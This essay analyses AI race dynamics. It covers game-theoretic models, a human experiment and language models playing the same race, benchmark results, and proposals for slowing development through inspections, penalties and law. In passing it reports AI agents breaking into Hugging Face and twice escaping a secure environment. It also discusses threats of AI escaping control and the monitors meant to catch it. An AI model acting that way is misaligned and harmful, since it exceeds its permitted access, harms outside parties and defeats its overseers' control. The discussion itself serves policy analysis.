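Their advice seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which information makes things worse. But teams in that earlier model choose once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to hurry. When developers can respond to each other, the same knowledge lets them punish a rival that speeds up and reward one that slows down.

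Responses have to come in time, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm gets very unreliable news of the other, it may expect its rival to notice its stop too late to follow. Both may then race until disaster strikes, which could not happen between two rational firms with perfect information. If each firm thinks the other is probably irrational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they have moderate trust in each other's rationality, they may either stop at once or race to ruin.

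Both papers by Fudenberg and Koh have only two firms, and a third could change the result. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that the danger depends on the most advanced AI, not on the total amount of development. If two firms kept to the safe pace and a third raced on, the risk would soon be as high as if all three had raced. One determined holdout would therefore undo all the benefit of the others' restraint, compared with about half in Gan's model. The Fudenberg and Koh model is closer to the truth if the worst threat is the first AI strong enough to escape control, since that threat comes from the leader. Gan's is closer if any of several systems could escape, because each developer that slows down then removes some of the risk.

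A firm that has fallen behind is not always the most likely to hold out. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the weaker state is the one that keeps racing. Laboratory tests of race models, including *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), are also relevant.

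### When regulation helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) argues that it is sometimes a mistake for a government to force precautions on developers who can't restrain themselves. In its model, a race takes W rounds. Each round brings a small income, and the first team to finish wins a large prize. Safe teams pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams skip them and move at a higher speed s, but with probability p<sub>r</sub> they suffer a setback and lose everything. Teams tend to copy others that are doing well rather than calculate the best strategy.

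If all teams are unsafe, they finish s times as fast, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p<sub>r</sub>. When the prize is close, they are therefore better off all being safe if p<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/s.

Which type teams copy depends on how each does against both kinds of opponent. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 0.5. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, for a total of 1.5. It collects this s times as fast if it avoids a setback. Safety therefore spreads only when p<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/(3s).

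At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams choose safety without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, all teams would do better by being safe, but recklessness spreads, so regulation helps. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation does harm below 33%, because it delays benefits that are worth the risk.

The advice changes when the prize is distant. In Han and colleagues' examples, the prize is 10,000 and the regular income is 4 a round. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, so speed matters most. If it lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, and teams care mostly about their regular income. They may then be too cautious, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging more risk.

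This advice makes sense for ordinary products but is a poor guide to superintelligence. The model's measure of welfare is the average payoff to the developers. Han and colleagues also check the case where the developers share the damage, and the conclusions for a close prize still hold. But the measure still leaves out people outside the race. If a setback could kill them, a 30% risk would not be acceptable just because the developers gained on average.

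The result for larger groups is more relevant here. With many teams and a close prize, there is no longer a range in which safety spreads by itself, and regulation helps over a wider range. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and one is enough to beat the careful teams unless it suffers a setback first.

### Charging developers for the risk they add

Regulation needs a regulator with power over every developer, and no such body exists worldwide. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) proposes a voluntary substitute, a go-between that arranges deals among AI companies and charges them for the risk those deals create. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax.

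The proposal builds on the "suicide region" in Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In this region, two rivals race to launch an AI even though launching it has a negative expected value. Suppose a working AI would be worth 50, with 80% going to the first to launch and 20% to the second. Launching costs the leader 10, the AI is safe with probability 80%, and each rival loses 200 in a disaster. On average the leader then gets −18 and the follower −32. Both would prefer no launch, but each would rather lead than follow. Since both lose the same amount in a disaster, a worse disaster doesn't weaken the incentive to go first. With these numbers, the region disappears only when the AI is at least 98.3% likely to be safe.

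Kapelko's go-between would try to raise that probability. It would find companies that could profit from sharing computing power, data or designs, and it would handle the contracts and checks that make such deals hard to arrange. Because the deals would also speed up AI, each would carry a fee equal to the expected damage from the extra speed. The fees would pay for alignment research, the study of how to make AI do what people intend.

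For instance, suppose a deal is worth 20 to two companies together, arranging it themselves would cost 15, and the go-between charges 8. Each company gains 6 by using the go-between and 2.5 without it. After one deal, they might be tempted to arrange the next themselves and save 4 each. The go-between would exclude companies that did this, so each would lose 6 on every later deal, which should deter them if they expect enough deals.

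The weakest assumption is that companies could afford the fee. If a deal raised the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one in a thousand, the proper fee would be $100 billion. Few deals would be worth that much, and without deals there would be no money for research. A lower fee would attract companies but wouldn't cover all of the added danger. Either way, companies would pay only for the extra speed from the deals, not for the racing they already do.

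The research could also backfire, since work on making models more reliable often makes them more capable. Kapelko proves that if too much of the money ends up advancing capabilities, arranging more deals can't make the plan work, and a rich go-between is worse than none. The go-between would therefore have to estimate how much each project it paid for was likely to advance capabilities. It would also have to start before any developer was close to launching.

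Governments are the most obvious holdouts. An American or Chinese national project could ignore the go-between. Kapelko replies that the two would not have shared resources with each other anyway. This is true, but it only explains why the go-between would lose little business, and the national project would still be racing. A holdout wouldn't ruin the plan entirely, because it could use any alignment research the fund published. But it could also launch before the research was finished, and the go-between couldn't stop it.

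## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

Formal race models assume that developers either calculate their best choice or copy whoever is doing well. To see what people actually do, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of strangers compete in a simple race and paid them according to the result (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, July 2026).

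### The rules, and one race worked by hand

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each person earned £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

Each player ran an imaginary company with one rival. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players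 who tied got 50 each.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who tied also faced this risk, but losers did not, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

Here is an invented race of five rounds with a maximum risk of 60%.

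| Round | A chooses | B chooses | Points (A, B) | Total steps (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6, 2.4 | 2, 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2, 2 | 3.5, 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4, 0.6 | 6.5, 6 |

A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points, including the prize. But A chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so A has a 36% chance of losing them all. On average A ends up with 69.4 points, or £1.39, while B is certain to keep 6.6 points.

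The players were level before the fifth round, with two Unsafe choices each. If they had known that this round was the last, their average payoffs would have been these:

| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 43.3, 43.3 | 6.6, 69.4 |
| **A chooses Unsafe** | 69.4, 6.6 | 37.1, 37.1 |

The last round is a prisoner's dilemma. One more Unsafe choice raises A's risk only from 24% to 36%, but can win A the whole prize instead of half. The round would still be a prisoner's dilemma if the maximum risk were 90%.

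The race looks different if each player has to make one choice and keep to it throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han give formulas for the average payoffs, which produce these figures:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | I alone am Unsafe | Both Unsafe | I alone am Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, both players are slightly better off if both race. At 60% and 90% they are in a stag hunt, where the trust they need is about 68% and 3% respectively. However, the real players could change their minds every round. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step, and in a nine-round race it carries a risk of only 10% even when the maximum is 90%. So a player may be happy to avoid an all-out race but still be tempted to choose Unsafe occasionally.

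### What the players did

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe about as often at both levels.

The 10% group, which the researchers added later, took more risks than the other two. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer clear after adjusting for factors such as nationality. The groups differed from the start, as about 69% of players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

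People responded to the danger much less than theory suggests. In the researchers' model, players tend to copy successful strategies. When this tendency is strong, nearly everyone plays Unsafe at 60% danger and Safe at 90%. The model matches the real players only if it includes a lot of random behaviour.

The rival's last move better predicted what a player would do. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. A player with a 45% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have a 66% chance after the rival chose Unsafe. The researchers' preplanned analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, found a weaker effect that narrowly missed statistical significance. But the computer had paired strangers at random, so if both members of a pair became reckless, they had probably influenced each other.

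The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this result is barely significant, and only when the analysis controls for first-round choices. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates lean slightly the other way, with leaders more likely to choose it again. Position is hard to study here because Unsafe choices move a player forward, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in front. This can hide any effect of being behind.

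Players' willingness to take risks barely predicted how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each person picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70 points. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found a correlation of −0.015 between the gamble people picked and how often they chose Unsafe, which means risk preference accounts for about 0.02% of the variation between players. However, players whose first choice was Unsafe tended to choose it more often later.

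These results suggest that replacing reckless executives with cautious ones might change less than hoped, since cautious people also raced when their rivals did. They also suggest that seeing a rival choose Safe may lead a player to choose Safe too. But Fernández Domingos and Han controlled only the maximum risk. The rival's moves and the gap between the players arose during play, so the experiment can't prove that either one caused a player's next choice. Secretly pairing people with a computer whose moves were fixed in advance would give a clearer answer.

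### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, compared with 56% for people. The three Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time.

The models also differed in how they reacted to risk. The figures here for people leave out the first round, and each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

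| Unsafe choices when the maximum risk is | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk grew, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed their choices. Claude Opus 5 changed its choices the most, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%.

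GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but no model reproduced the variety among people. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. If rival companies ever took strategic advice from the same model, they might all speed up at once.

A model's choices in such a race depend heavily on the attitude to risk its user tells it to adopt. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing had one of six levels of risk tolerance. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

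It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about updating the state of the race after a move and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The larger models may well do better, but their sensible-looking choices are not evidence that they worked out the odds.

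For races with more companies, Pham and colleagues used only the two OpenAI models.

| Number of companies | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as companies were added. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe far more often here than in the two-player race, but the two sets of races also differed in other ways, so the extra rivals may not be the reason. Adding companies also made the instructions longer and changed the payoffs. If everyone chose Safe, each company earned 1 point a round with two companies, earned nothing with four, and lost 0.2 points with five. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, a question on which the formal models give conflicting results.

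In GPT-5-nano's races, companies in last place chose Unsafe 33% of the time and leaders 20% when the instructions didn't describe the executive. When the instructions described a bold executive, the order reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63% of the time and those in last place 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect that the most reckless companies had simply moved into the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

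### Stories about AI rivals

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on dilemmas told as stories. GPT-5.1 turned risks from a public database into 1,535 scenarios, each matched to one of six simple games. In one scenario, two AI companies are about to release systems that will manage power grids, and each must either delay to finish its safety work or rush. In another, two rival countries decide whether to limit autonomous weapons.

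Fifteen models advised both sides of each story without knowing what the other side would do. They reached the best joint outcome in 61% of cases overall, 47% of prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of stag hunts. Results varied widely around these averages.

| Both sides cooperate | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
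| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a player the higher payoff, than in the stag hunt, where cooperating gives the higher payoff if the other side also cooperates. A player who cared only about payoffs would do the reverse. The models seem to have responded to the stakes described in the stories that framed the games. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the numbers, Claude 4.5 Opus's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 98% to zero. An executive who asks such a model for advice might get a different answer by giving it a spreadsheet than by describing the people at risk.

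The original version of this test, *GT-HarmBench*, appeared in February 2026 with 2,009 scenarios and an overall result of 62%, and its figures are still in circulation. *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a summary of that version, gives 44% for the prisoner's dilemma and calls this comparable to people, who cooperate 40–60% of the time. But the 44% is the share of cases in which both sides cooperate, while the human figure appears to be the share of individuals who do. Two people who each independently cooperate half the time will both cooperate only 25% of the time, so on this measure the models were more cooperative than the comparison implies.

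Each model was also playing against a copy of itself. When Cobben and colleagues combined the answers of different models, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by about 13 percentage points on average, and by 44 points for Claude 4.5 Opus. A cooperative model does well with its own copy but can't make a rival's model cooperate.

Cobben and colleagues also tested changes to the situation. The most effective was telling each side that a trusted mediator recommended the cooperative choice, which raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points across the six models tested. Because the prompt named the choice, some of this gain may have come from the models doing as they were told.

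Promises from the other side helped overall but did harm in Chicken, a game in which each player does best to press on if the other gives way, but both pressing on is the worst outcome. Models that were told the other side would give way often pressed on. Because both sides were told this, the share of games ending in the worst outcome rose from 6% to 26%, and to 38% when the promise was a binding contract. A developer's announcement that it will stop could likewise lead a rival to press on if the rival sees the race as a game of Chicken.

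### How the real race differs

In the human experiment, only a player who takes the risk and wins faces the danger. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and your rival plays Unsafe in all nine rounds. You then do better by losing than by tying. If you start with Safe and then copy the rival, you finish half a step behind, the rival bears the risk, and you keep 16.6 points for certain. Playing Unsafe from the start gets you a tie and an average of 6.8 points.

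If a setback wiped out both players' points, staying behind would be worth only 1.7 on average, because the rival would probably ruin you anyway. If a tie still involved just one 90% risk, racing would be worth 6.8, so a selfish player should race. The experiment may therefore make people look more careful than they would be if everyone shared the danger. The opposite holds if each reckless player adds a separate 90% risk of ruining both, because racing is then worth only 0.7. People who care about strangers might also be more careful when other lives depend on their choice, which the experiment could not measure.

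The size of the loss probably has the opposite effect. A setback left the winner with nothing, but a player who stayed Safe against an Unsafe rival got only about 5 points. Losing the race was almost as bad as the worst outcome, so it was reasonable to gamble. For most people, a catastrophe from superintelligence would be far worse than coming second, so the experiment may exaggerate how willing they would be to risk one by racing.

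The stakes were also tiny. People may take risks with £2 that they would never take with their lives, but the head of an AI company could gain billions and a place in history. The experiment can't show which of these matters more. The wording may have affected choices too. Calling an option "Unsafe" warns people against it, whereas an executive may think of the same decision as keeping to the schedule. But the instructions also described the prize as "technological supremacy", which encourages people to try to win.

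The players were 28 years old on average, and they were not running companies. Leaders of AI companies might race harder, because they are probably more competitive than most people and have investors who may punish delay. The finding about gambles is some evidence against an effect of personality, but not against an effect of investors.

Company heads also have advantages that should make restraint easier for them than it was for the players. The players were anonymous strangers who met for one short race, and the rules gave them no way to talk, make a contract or punish each other afterwards. Heads of companies know one another, expect to compete for years and can ask a government to enforce a deal.

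## How an agreement to slow down could hold

Since September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies have been asking governments for rules that would slow them all down. The employees' letter in July had already asked for the means to slow down, but neither the letter nor the executives' statements bind anyone. To hold, an agreement would need a limit that everyone interprets the same way, a way to detect breaches, and a penalty larger than the gain from cheating. It would also have to deal with developers who never signed.

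### Choosing what to limit

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. But better methods let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit weakens every year. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed rules would start with a computing threshold, review it at least once a year, and eventually replace it with thresholds based on what a model can do. Those thresholds would be closer to what people fear, but developers can dispute a test result more easily than a count of chips.

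On 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed humans, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Each company would have to prove that its safeguards worked before it crossed the next capability threshold.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would make companies wait before using a much more capable new model to help improve later ones. The wait would at first be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could lengthen it. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, by which he means AI building its own successors without human involvement or understanding.

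A date is easy to check, but a waiting period may not delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research slowed little during the wait because researchers kept using the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, one extra year would require a wait of nearly six months. The estimate depends on how much better each new AI system is than the last, but it suggests that Amodei's opening figure is too low for his purpose.

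### Seeing a breach

To guard against cheating by companies, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every leading company host a team from an outside organisation like METR in its offices, with the same kind of access as employees. The team would check whether the company kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to the plan at once and has since begun working with such evaluators.

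Evaluators inside a company could notice a forbidden use of an AI model much sooner than outsiders waiting for its release. Speed matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long delay in detection makes cheating worthwhile. But evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissals may have discouraged staff from doing so. A company could also pick a lenient evaluator. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators would be rated and assigned to companies, and companies would have to produce a risk report every six months and give notice of serious security incidents within 15 days.

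Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other's inspectors such access to a military project. An agreement between states would therefore rely more on tracking chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require, within 180 days, a way to verify the location of exported chips. For example, chips might contact a server from time to time. This would help find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show what a chip is computing.

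In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to check whether chips were being used for forbidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a record of the model it was training, and its owner would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to see whether the log was true. The sample can be small. If a country secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This method would not detect training on unregistered chips, because inspectors would sample only from the register.

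Governments need to prepare a lot before they could rely on any of this. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical skills together.

### Making cheating unprofitable

Let G be what a developer gains by cheating, d the chance that inspectors catch it in time, and F the penalty. Assume that a developer they catch also loses the gain, because the regulator makes it delete the model. On average, cheating then brings in

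(1 − d)G − dF,

and it stops paying when F is greater than G(1 − d)/d. The table shows the average result of cheating, in billions of dollars, when G is $10 billion.

| Penalty | 20% chance of detection | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | +7.7 | +4.3 | +0.8 |
| $20 billion | +4.0 | −5.0 | −14.0 |
| $50 billion | −2.0 | −20.0 | −38.0 |

A company with annual revenue of $50 billion that faced a fine of $1.5 billion, or 3% of revenue, would still profit on average from cheating even if inspectors caught it four times out of five. A fine of $20 billion deters cheating if the chance of detection is above one third. Repeated inspections also help, because a 20% chance of detection in each quarter adds up to 59% over a year. That turns the expected gain of $4 billion in the middle row into an expected loss of nearly $8 billion.

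Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework included civil penalties that were tied to a company's global annual revenue and would rise with repeated violations. Whether they would deter anyone depends on the percentage. Raising penalties for repeated violations is also less useful here than in most industries, because the first serious violation might lead to catastrophe.

If the secret project might produce a superintelligence worth $1 trillion to its owner, deterring it with an 80% chance of detection would take a fine of $250 billion, which few companies could pay. With a 99% chance, about $10 billion would be enough. When the prize is that large, spending money on inspection deters cheating more effectively than raising the fine. The inspectors must also arrive before the project finishes, since nobody may be able to punish the winner afterwards.

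No court can fine China or the United States for breaking an agreement, but each can threaten to resume its own programme, withhold chips or sabotage the other's data centres. If both think the danger is high enough to make the race a stag hunt, in which each prefers to slow down as long as the other does, inspections would serve mainly to reassure each that the other is complying.

### Companies that slowed down alone

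OpenAI has twice paused some of its training without waiting for an agreement. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It also adopted new rules that require automated monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity (Fortune, 2026). Staff must then stop the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI paused training again in late September, when its agents escaped from a secure environment for a second time.

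Anthropic did not follow in August. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei called this a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

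Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. But investors did not seem to mind the announcement. The technology blogger Michael Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. He also listed costlier steps, including pausing the general release of new frontier models and moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security.

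Olle Häggström (2026) was unimpressed by waits of 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of full self-improvement and the point at which people lose control, so six waits would postpone disaster by 84 days at most. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and raise the alarm. Supporters call this policy SURA, for Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness. Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have replied to him.

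SURA's success would depend more on how other people react than on how many hours of research it removes. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slows down alone, it achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. A dramatic stop by a market leader might achieve more if it persuaded a government to act, or less if the leader's customers and staff moved to a competitor. OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of how people would react, because each lasted only days or weeks and followed one of the company's own failures.

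### Who backed Amodei, and what his critics suspect

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. The first was the evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. In the third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

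Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. The voluntary White House accord followed on 29 September. In November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law covering only companies at or near the frontier:

- risk assessments whenever a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally;
- testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training as well as release;
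- embedded evaluators;
- the waiting period;
- capability thresholds that a model may not cross without matching gains in safety.

States could pass stricter laws of their own. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after the first essay, there were no new laws.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. He argued that a giant with one family of models can absorb the fixed cost of audits more easily than a business that makes many small custom models. This is a fair warning about rules that spread beyond their original targets, but it is less convincing against a law that covers only companies at the frontier.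 A narrower law leaves more out, though, and safety advocates also worry about small models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

Sacks had offered an alternative in September, telling the companies to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return, and to let product liability discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability works well when a product injures some customers and the maker can pay them. Like a fine, it is weak when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody to sue.

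Other critics doubt Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the competition Amodei wants to slow. Scientific American noted that an earlier Anthropic call for a coordinated slowdown, in June, came days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A leader would benefit from a rule that kept everyone in their present order. However, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader who sincerely fears losing control is also the first to favour slowing down, so we can't tell from Anthropic's position which explanation is right.

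### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Competitors who agree to produce less usually break the law. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of paying customers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

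The executives had disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust exemption. Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or new legislation. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to settle the matter in Congress. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and protection from antitrust law.

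Specialists mostly think a coordinated slowdown doesn't need a general antitrust exemption. Most experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller finds that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the request for an exemption a ruse.

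An agreement to share safety test results is much easier to defend than an agreement to release fewer models, but only the second would slow the race directly. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the state instead of bargaining with one another. It would also bind any company that refused to bargain.

### What governments would have to accept

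A national law would still leave other countries free to continue. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. He rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because he thinks people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they couldn't.

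The two halves of his policy towards China are in tension. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official might reasonably conclude that a slowdown on these terms would make an American lead permanent. But a country with fewer advanced chips is less able to run a secret project, and America could offer more chips in exchange for inspections.

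Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to go much further. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide halt to the race to superintelligence and suggests international monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than about eight of the best ones from 2024. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the book's website, says that a plan is not workable if it fails when Altman refuses. They argue that OpenAI's backers might replace him if he tried to close the company, and that another company or country would carry on if he succeeded. They would take advice from people who understand chips, data centres and the monitoring of foreign states, and give AI companies no veto.

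They expected company heads to object loudly to any plan that would work. Amodei supports a slower pace but rejects a pause, which is consistent with that prediction. The main disagreement is about p. If careful developers can make the risk very small, as Amodei believes, a halt gives up a great deal for little. But if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, slowing the race only delays the same outcome by a few months.

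Neither the American nor the Chinese government is close to a halt. Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, and Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders in November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that America opposed robust regulation. His administration has nevertheless agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which it announced during a state visit in September. Xi Jinping has also spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI. A hotline gives each side a way to explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack or a broken promise, though it does not limit AI development.

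### What an agreement might miss or cost

A state could sign the agreement and cheat in secret. Today a project at the frontier needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies, but that may not last. If a forbidden system takes 100,000 chips now, and better methods cut the number to a third each year, it will take about 3,700 in three years, and inspectors will be looking for one ordinary-sized building. So an agreement based on chips would work best at first. It would have to restrict research into more efficient training, or lead to a better arrangement, before forbidden systems needed so few chips that they were easy to build in secret.

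Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are a different problem. At the beginning of December 2026 the best of them, a Chinese model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. If only the leading American companies paused for a year, open models could pass them well before the year was over. Open developers learn a good deal from the leaders, so a pause might slow them too. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so an agreement would need to cover these developers before they reached the limit.

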